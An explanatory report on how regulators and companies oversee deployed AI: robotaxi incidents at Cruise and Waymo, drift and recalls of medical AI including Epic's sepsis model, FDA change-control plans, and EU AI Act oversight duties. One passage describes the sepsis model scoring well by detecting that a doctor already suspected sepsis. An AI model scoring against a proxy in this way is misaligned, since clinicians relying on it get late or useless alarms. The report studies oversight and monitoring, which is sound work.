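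A robotaxi company can quickly restrict where and when its cars drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected the water, slowed down and drove on. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed its maps and weather controls the same day to keep all 3,791 of its cars off fast roads that were likely to flood. In early May, it was still developing a permanent repair. In the meantime, the restriction kept the cars away from deep water, though it didn't make them better at recognising it.

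When a car cannot continue its trip, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that makes a crash as unlikely as possible. This is the road equivalent of a safe state. The car may pull over to the kerb, which means driving further when it may be faulty, or stop in the lane, which blocks traffic.

When a car's software is uncertain, it can request help from a remote assistant, who looks at the scene and gives information or advice but does not steer. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reported that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that about half work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The Office of Senator Markey had questioned seven companies about their assistants,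 and the answers suggested that each company decides for itself how much network delay is dangerous.

The last means of control is a software update, which can change how every car in the fleet drives without bringing any of them into a garage.

### Cruise: a pullover that dragged a pedestrian

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an unidentified driver hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk in central San Francisco, and the pedestrian fell into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over the pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 mph before its final stop. This account comes from the *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued three weeks later.

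The second movement was an attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. The software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, and its rule after a side impact was to clear the lane. That rule is sensible after most minor collisions, since a car stopped in traffic can cause another crash. Here the car needed to stay still because a person was underneath it, which the software did not recognize.

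Cruise met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped. Nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again, and the DMV learned of it from another government agency. The DMV asked for the rest of the footage, received it on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

The suspension therefore came 22 days after the harm. The DMV went the first 11 days without the full video and took another 11 to decide what to do, and Cruise kept its permits throughout. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that poor internet connections had probably hampered video playback at some meetings with regulators, and that Cruise staff had relied on the video instead of describing what happened. Even on that charitable account, Cruise knew about the dragging before the DMV did.

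The order suspended the permit on the grounds that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Either ground alone allowed a suspension. Cruise could ask for a hearing within five days, but the suspension would stay in effect while it waited. Police could impound any car that operated under the suspended permit. To get the permit back, Cruise had to show that it had corrected the deficiencies. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date for the suspension. The DMV also suspended the permit for driverless testing, but Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board.

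California's order did not apply in other states, but Cruise paused its driverless service in those states two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to install software that would keep them stationary after a similar collision. The later fines were small. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services. It also agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, for incomplete crash reports, and to pay $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report.

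These penalties total about $2.1 million, while General Motors had put more than $10 billion into the business. Losing its permit and the trust of the officials who could restore it hurt Cruise far more. Cruise never resumed driverless rides in California, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, as human drivers are taught to do. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, however, a car requested confirmation from remote assistance and waited for the answer before crossing. Waymo had adopted these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was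 smaller.

According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the utilities commission, the first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual volume, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and started to park the cars or call them back.

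An invented example shows why such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose 800 cars share 20 assistants, who each need half a minute per request, so together they can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car needs help after every 30 minutes of driving, about 27 requests arrive a minute and hardly any car has to wait. If a power cut then makes each car need help after every 10 minutes of driving, the fleet would send 80 requests a minute, twice what the assistants can handle. The queue grows until about 400 cars are stopped and blocking the road, because the 400 still driving then send only 40 requests a minute. Each stopped car waits about 10 minutes.

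A test of one car at one dark traffic light would not have revealed this problem, because each car did what its designers intended. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. The confirmation rule was part of the design, so the distinction is not entirely clean, but it puts the fault in the right place. Waymo seems to have had no adequate procedure for hundreds of cars needing confirmation at once, although it had one for a single car.

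Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or more and met the commission's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches the number of remaining stops. It also reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes such as congestion.

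The disruption to emergency services was worse than these figures indicate. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case.

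Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out. No regulator had ordered the pause or set conditions for ending it. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The alert shortens detection, the first term in the timing condition for a successful intervention. Reducing requests probably matters more, because it also keeps assistants free for cars with other problems. Waymo told the commission that the episode raised no safety or reliability issue that needed new rules. City officials were less satisfied, and at a hearing in March the company would not tell them how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

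### School buses and the recall that came after the repair

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, and other drivers must wait. Waymo's cars did so until a software change caused some that had stopped to drive on past the stop arm. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. The cars already had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. The new release changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users, and as a result the software treated some stopped cars as obstructing the bus.

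The first known case occurred on 22 September, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car passing a bus as children got off. On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee approved a software change outside the usual release schedule. The company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing 56 days after the first known case.

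Waymo's safety board did not decide on a recall until 2 December, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 cars. By then, every car had had the new software for more than three weeks. A recall of ordinary cars starts a long effort to get owners to take them to a garage, and some never do. Waymo owned every affected car, so it had no one to notify. The recall was therefore mostly a public record of the defect and its repair, but it was useful because it gave NHTSA a specific claim to check.

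The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, and it recorded a 20th on 1 December, two weeks after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reported that the district asked Waymo to stop operating while children travel to and from school, and that Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment" and refused. NHTSA had asked the company whether it would comply with the district's request but had not ordered it to. The district could not order a halt either, because Texas law barred local authorities from regulating driverless cars. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January.

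One of the later cases had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked remote assistance whether the bus had active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Preventing the car from putting the bus's progress first would not have helped, because it drove on after a person gave it the wrong answer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, is still examining the case. Because a recall repairs a particular defect, it may not prevent every violation of the traffic law, which prohibits passing the bus whatever the reason. Human drivers break that law too, and five other vehicles passed the same bus.

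On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether an earlier recall had worked. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the repair was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This is strong evidence that the violation recurred, but not that the original software fault did. NHTSA has not concluded that the repair failed, and it could still demand a new or wider recall. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how bad the problem was.

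### The powers in force in late 2026

California approved a broad revision of its rules on 28 April 2026. The main powers over driverless cars now stand as follows.

| Power | Who holds it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant or suspend a permit | California DMV | In force |
| Restrict fleet size, location, speed or weather | California DMV | Adopted April 2026 |
| Issue a notice of noncompliance for a traffic violation | Police in California | In force since 1 July 2026 |
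| Order driverless cars out of an emergency area | Local emergency officials in California | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Require crash reports | NHTSA | In force since 2021 |
| Investigate defects and require recalls | NHTSA | In force |
| Approve automated lane-keeping under UN Regulation 157 | Countries that apply it | In force since January 2021 |
| Approve driverless cars under the broader UN regulation | Countries that apply it | Not yet in force |

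California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a staged permit process. For ordinary cars, a company must test for at least 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then at least 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Companies must also submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that their vehicles, software and operations are safe. The mileage requirement is low, since Waymo's fleet drives 50,000 miles in about two hours, and a test that short is unlikely to include a city-wide power cut. The safety case is a better way to examine what happens when every car needs help at once.

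Under the new rules, the DMV could limit a company's fleet or keep it out of certain places. This fills a gap, because a regulator that can only suspend a permit or leave it alone will hesitate to act on a fault that appears for two hours on school days. Such targeted restrictions would have suited the problem in Austin, but the DMV has no authority in Texas.

Police could not easily ticket a car without a driver, so California introduced the notice of noncompliance. The company must forward each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer believed the driving put people at risk. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns that the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that fails to do so. A notice carries no automatic fine, which critics see as a weakness. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now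 get citations*, Koopman said that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a large company anyway, and that the consequences of the record are what matter. The Austin tickets support this view, since 19 of them at $300 each would total $5,700, a trivial sum for a company that provides 400,000 rides a week.

The emergency rules respond to failures like those in San Francisco. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and must direct their cars to leave a closed area within two minutes of an order. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* confirms that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not the car's departure, so a robotaxi stuck behind another at a dark traffic light could receive the instruction on time and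 still be unable to leave.

Federal crash reporting works reasonably fast for the events it covers. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January. But the reporting duty covers only crashes. The school-bus violations caused none, and the power cut mainly caused problems other than crashes. California's new rules also require data on system failures, hard braking and immobilised vehicles, so an episode like the power cut should appear in the official record.

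Outside the United States, many countries approve vehicles under UN regulations. Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on a motorway while a driver remains ready to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop itself. A broader draft regulation would cover cars with no driver at all. It requires a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, and tests on tracks and real roads. After approval, the company would have to monitor its vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authority. A UN working party backed the draft in January 2026 and sent it to a vote in June. Governments have six months to object to a newly adopted regulation, so it could not take effect before the end of 2026. The United States does not belong to the UN agreement under which these regulations are made, and it does not approve cars before sale in this way.

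### Do the cars crash less?

Waymo's main defence against tighter limits is its safety record. When it announced the school-bus recall, it said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). The figure matches a 2025 study by Waymo's own researchers, which compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance there. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injuries.

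Waymo evaluated itself, but its crash data come from reports it must file with NHTSA, so outsiders can check that half of the comparison. The human crash rate is less certain because police never hear of many minor crashes, and the researchers had to estimate how many. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the study does not show that a Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Nor does it cover deaths well, because they are too rare. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, and at four million miles a week Waymo's fleet needs about six months to drive that far.

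Even so, the adjustments alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large, and Waymo's cars probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. But an average over tens of millions of miles is weak evidence about the software now on the road. The school-bus fault arrived in a single release and spread through the fleet within weeks, and it would barely change an average that covers years of earlier versions. Crash rates also omit delays to emergency services, such as the ambulance that waited 40 minutes.

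The crash evidence affects how a regulator should intervene. If the cars are safer than the drivers who would replace them, suspending the whole fleet may cause some injuries as well as prevent others. Keeping the cars away from school routes for two hours a day would lose much less of that safety benefit.

### A licence, a known fleet and a link to every car

Waymo could restrict 3,791 cars on the day of a flood because it knew each car's location and software version and could reach it remotely. The same remote connection can also spread a mistake. A faulty release can make thousands of cars misjudge a school bus, whereas a human driver's misjudgment affects only one vehicle. Waymo installs its releases in stages, which limits the damage only if someone notices the fault before the last stage. In the autumn of 2025, the first known school bus violation came after the faulty release was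 widespread.

A link to every car also does not help an authority that cannot compel the company to use it. California could stop Cruise because Cruise needed a state permit, but San Francisco's mayor and the Austin school district had to ask Waymo to act. During the power cut, the mayor phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask that the company remove its cars. Waymo suspended its service in San Francisco, where its cars were visibly stuck, but refused to do so in Austin, where it thought the risk was acceptable.

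A regulator can only act on what it knows. Cruise had the full video 11 days before the DMV did, and Waymo knew of its first school-bus case before any official. A duty to report helps, but it relies on the company to describe its own failures accurately, and Cruise did not. The Austin district's buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm, so the district could count the violations without relying on Waymo and show that they had continued after the repair.

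## Medical AI: planned changes and monitoring after approval

Hospitals that use AI to detect disease rarely have anything like Austin's school-bus cameras to check it. If the software fails to flag a patient, a doctor may find the disease days later by other means, and nobody records a software failure. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,600 AI-enabled medical devices by December 2026. It can order a dangerous device off the market only after it learns of the danger.

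### How a model gets worse without changing

Two numbers usually summarise the accuracy of a diagnostic model. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients that the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag. Suppose a hospital runs a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have the disease. The model flags 80 of the 100 sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so 80 of the 170 patients it flags (47%) have the disease.

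The hospital then extends the model to wards where only 2% of patients have the disease. Among 1,000 of these patients, the model flags 16 of the 20 sick ones and 98 of the 980 healthy ones, so 16 of 114 alarms are right, or 14%. A nurse who used to find a sick patient behind about every second alarm now has to check seven. In general:

*share of alarms that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))*

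Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease. The same software runs in both wards, with the same sensitivity and specificity. A manufacturer that retested the model on its original data would find nothing wrong. The hospital would notice the decline only if somebody compared alarms with final diagnoses, and by then the staff might already be ignoring the alarms.

Drift can also lower sensitivity and specificity themselves. The FDA lists changes in clinical practice as a cause, according to 24x7, a trade magazine for hospital technicians. For example, a hospital that buys a new scanner may send the model images unlike those it was trained on. The model itself can cause drift when doctors respond to its alarms by ordering more tests, which changes the data it receives.

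### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The software had scored each patient every 15 minutes, and the researchers compared these scores with which patients developed sepsis.

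Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays (7%), and the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%). It raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, but patients developed sepsis in only 843 of them (12%). An alarm could have helped most when a patient with sepsis had not received antibiotics in time, but the model flagged such patients in only 183 stays.

The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would yield an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.63 in Michigan, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

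At a prevalence of 7%, the invented model above would have been right in about 38% of its alarms, so a low rate of disease does not explain this result. The main problem was what Epic had trained its model to predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. A model can score well against that definition by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, when an alarm is of little use. Singh criticized Epic for using a definition that matters less to patients, not for a faulty analysis.

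Later evaluations of the Epic sepsis model reached similar conclusions. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of its alerts in 2023. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that it caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments in Texas, with a median warning time of zero.

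Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. It uses a different statistical method, defines sepsis by clinical criteria instead of billing codes, and is trained on each hospital's own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed it through 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. To compare the health systems, they set the alarm at each one to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

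| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Score that triggers the alarm | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The model was best at telling patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon because sepsis was less common. If sepsis were as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, about half of the alarms would be correct. A hospital also can't simply copy another's alarm threshold, because at Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have missed many of the cases it catches at its own threshold of 14.

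The new version is clearly better than the old one, which reached an AUC of only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. This result needs some caution because the study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alarm that prompts those orders can cause its own prediction to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in sepsis rates after the switch, so this effect is probably small. They did not test whether using the new model saves lives.

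By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after Epic released the replacement. Singh had argued in 2021 for more regulation of clinical software, and for open-source models that hospitals could easily test and turn off.

### Approving changes in advance

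An AI-enabled device can reach the American market by three routes. Nearly all take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The manufacturer does not have to run a prospective study in patients. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices.

A manufacturer generally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, whichever authorisation route it used. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software that its maker may want to retrain every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise such changes in advance, as part of the original application. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that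 these plans are available on all three routes.

Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the details. FDA first finalised the guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that such guidance creates no enforceable duties. An authorised plan has more force, because a manufacturer may skip a new application only for changes that follow it.

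Vecchione reported in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan has three parts: a description of the planned modifications, a method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. To see how these fit together, suppose a company sells software that flags possible brain bleeds on CT scans of adults, so that a radiologist reads those scans first.

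In the description of modifications, the company might state that it will retrain the model on scans from additional makes of scanner, without changing the model's purpose or patients. The protocol specifies where the new scans come from, how the company retrains the model, and how well the new version must perform. In this case, the company sets aside 1,000 scans for testing, 200 of them with bleeds, and never trains the model on them. A new version must find at least as many bleeds as the old one overall, lose no more than two percentage points of sensitivity on any group of scanners, and keep its specificity at 88% or higher. The protocol also covers how the company installs the update, tells users about it, and restores the old version if necessary.

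The company then retrains the model for a new make of scanner:

| Result on the test scans | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds found, new make of scanner | 29 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Bleeds found, older makes | 151 of 160 | 149 of 160 |
| Bleeds found, all scanners | 180 of 200 | 186 of 200 |
| False alarms on scans without bleeds | 80 of 800 | 88 of 800 |

Sensitivity on the older makes falls by 1.3 points, and specificity falls from 90% to 89%. Both drops are within the limits, so the company may release the update without a new application. If the new version had found only 145 bleeds on the older makes, it would have failed, even though its overall total of 182 would still have been higher than the old version's.

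The impact assessment weighs the benefits of the planned change against its risks. In a hospital where 5% of scans show a bleed, the new version finds three more bleeds and raises 19 more false alarms in every 2,000 scans. The company could argue that this is acceptable because a radiologist reads every scan, so a false alarm only changes the order in which scans are read. The argument would fail if hospitals used the software to decide which scans radiologists could skip.

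Other changes to the same product would fall outside the plan:

| Change | New application? |
|---|---|
| Retrain for a new make of scanner and pass the tests | No |
| Correct a spelling mistake on the screen | No, because the change is not significant |
| Release a retrained version that failed a test | Yes |
| Use the software on children | Yes |
| Detect blood clots as well as bleeds | Yes |
| Let the software clear scans without a radiologist | Yes |
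| Lower the pass marks in the plan | Yes |

These plans are a sensible way to control the changes a manufacturer makes to a model. They do much less about drift, which occurs when the hospital or its patients change while the model stays the same. A company can plan to retrain the model if its performance declines, but someone still has to notice the decline. The test scans also become outdated, so an update can pass a test based on patients who no longer resemble those in the hospital.

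### Reports and recalls

After a device goes on sale, the FDA relies heavily on reports of harm. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. The limit is five working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries within ten working days, while reporting is voluntary for individual doctors. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

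Adverse event reporting works better for a broken pump than for a poor prediction. A patient whose sepsis the software missed looks much like any other patient with sepsis, so a doctor has to suspect the software before anyone files a report. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI-enabled devices. The search found no records for 826 of them. Of the 43 devices that companies had recalled, 22 had no matching record in either source. The search relied on product and company names, so it probably missed some records, but a regulator that waited for such reports would have had no warning about many of the recalled devices.

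A recall of a medical AI device can mean removing it or correcting it, for example with a software update or new instructions. A device being corrected may stay in the hospital throughout. Manufacturers start most recalls, but the FDA can order one if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, and it decides when a recall is complete. The United States recorded more than 1,100 device recalls of all kinds in 2025, including 145 in the most serious class, according to a Taiwanese news report by 康 (2026), *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款*.

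The most detailed count of recalls of AI devices is in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025). The study matched 950 devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024 and found that 60 of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, counting a recall that covered three devices as three. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls. The records showed 108 recalls still open, 20 of them after more than three years.

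Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of the device's clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. Part of that difference may arise because AI devices are newer, and one cleared in 2023 could not yet have been recalled in its fifth year. But Lee and colleagues also accounted for how long each device had been on sale, and estimated that 3.4% of devices are recalled in their first year, 6.5% within three years and 8.2% within five. The risk is therefore highest in the first year, when a device is first used on ordinary patients.

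Lee and colleagues found that devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. They did not adjust for whether the product included hardware, which seems to matter a great deal. In Ren and colleagues' sample, companies had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of standalone software.

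Ren and colleagues did adjust for hardware, and the link between clinical evidence and recalls weakened. Before adjustment, companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. For a typical device with no reported problems, the adjusted risk of recall within a year was an estimated 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlapped widely. The two samples share many devices, so they are not independent. Clinical testing probably prevents some recalls, but an effect as large as 2.8 is doubtful.

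### Measuring performance in hospitals

US rules do not generally require the maker of a cleared device to keep measuring its accuracy in use, whereas the EU imposes a general duty to monitor devices once they are on the market. The FDA can require follow-up studies of certain higher-risk devices and attach monitoring conditions to some authorisations. Otherwise, a device may stay on sale for years without anyone checking whether it still performs as it did in the application.

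The agency has started to look for a better method. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure performance in use and detect drift (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which also covers monitoring after sale (FDA, 2026). Neither document created a new duty. AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

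The most practical step so far is the FDA's contract with ECRI, a nonprofit that evaluates medical technology, to monitor the performance of AI-enabled devices. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December. 康 reported that participating hospitals will supply 12 months of data, ECRI will test selected devices in its own laboratory, and a public website will display the results. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, a doctor's blog post (Yesil, 2026), gives March 2027 as the end of hospital recruitment. If the 12 months start after that, the full results will not arrive before 2028. In August, ECRI had also expanded its medical device problem-reporting network to include AI errors.

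### Too little monitoring, or too much regulation?

Critics of the current rules argue that the FDA lets devices onto the market with little evidence and then fails to collect it afterwards. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the agency had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had evaluated three for outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The other devices' benefit to patients is therefore largely unknown, though they may still be accurate, since a company can test a model on stored scans. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

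Hospitals are poorly placed to fill the gap. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis models without checking them on their own patients. Even a hospital willing to check may have too few cases. If it treats 5,000 patients a year and 2% have the disease, it sees 100 cases a year. A measured sensitivity of 80% would then have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so a fall to 70% could take a year or more to establish. To measure sensitivity, doctors and analysts also have to review patients for whom the alarm never sounded, which is slow. Pooling data from many hospitals would provide more cases but do less to reduce the staff time needed.

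The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that poorly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber accepts that a device's risk depends on how independently it acts and how serious its errors would be. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants a separate framework for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves, which would neither regulate them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. The FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

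A rule that delayed an effective medical AI system by two years could lead to avoidable deaths. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts Epic's model with TREWS, a sepsis system that Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. In a study at several hospitals, the use of TREWS was associated with fewer deaths and faster antibiotic treatment.

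That is a good argument against demanding a long trial of every product before sale, but a much weaker one against monitoring, which happens while patients are already using the tool. Monitoring costs money too, but the manufacturer could pay for much of it, and scaling the duty to the device's risk would spare the simplest products. The evidence on early recalls suggests concentrating monitoring in the first year.

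Even with better data, each hospital would have to decide what to do about a bad result. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, urged hospitals to decide, before they buy a device, who has the authority to act if it fails. One person may need to override a single result immediately, another may need to suspend the device across a ward, and someone has to decide when it is safe to use again. The hospital also needs another way to do the work while the device is suspended. In Wong and colleagues' study, the best comparison would have been to run both sepsis models without alerting anyone, but the four health systems could not do that because they depended on the alarms to care for their patients.

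## The EU AI Act: from written requirement to recall

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, partly settles by law who may suspend a faulty model, which American hospitals largely have to work out for themselves. The Act assigns duties to the provider, which places an AI system on the market under its own name, and to the deployer, which uses the system in its own work. If they fail to correct a dangerous system, a national authority can order it off the market.

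The most demanding duties apply to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that already have to meet EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. None of these duties applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July 2026, about a week before the first were due to start. Separate powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, took effect on 2 August 2026.

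### From adjectives to duties

In late 2025 the European Commission said the high-risk rules aim for AI systems that are "safe, transparent, and reliable". The Act turns these qualities into duties, and *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows how the duties are worded after the July changes.

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds it chose beforehand. The process must account for what the provider learns after the system goes on sale.

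Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A robust system copes with errors and faults, for instance by switching to a backup. A secure system resists attempts to corrupt its training data or fool it with specially made inputs. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum. A company selling a crack detector to a railway would therefore be the first to decide what share of cracks the detector must find.

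*Article 14*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

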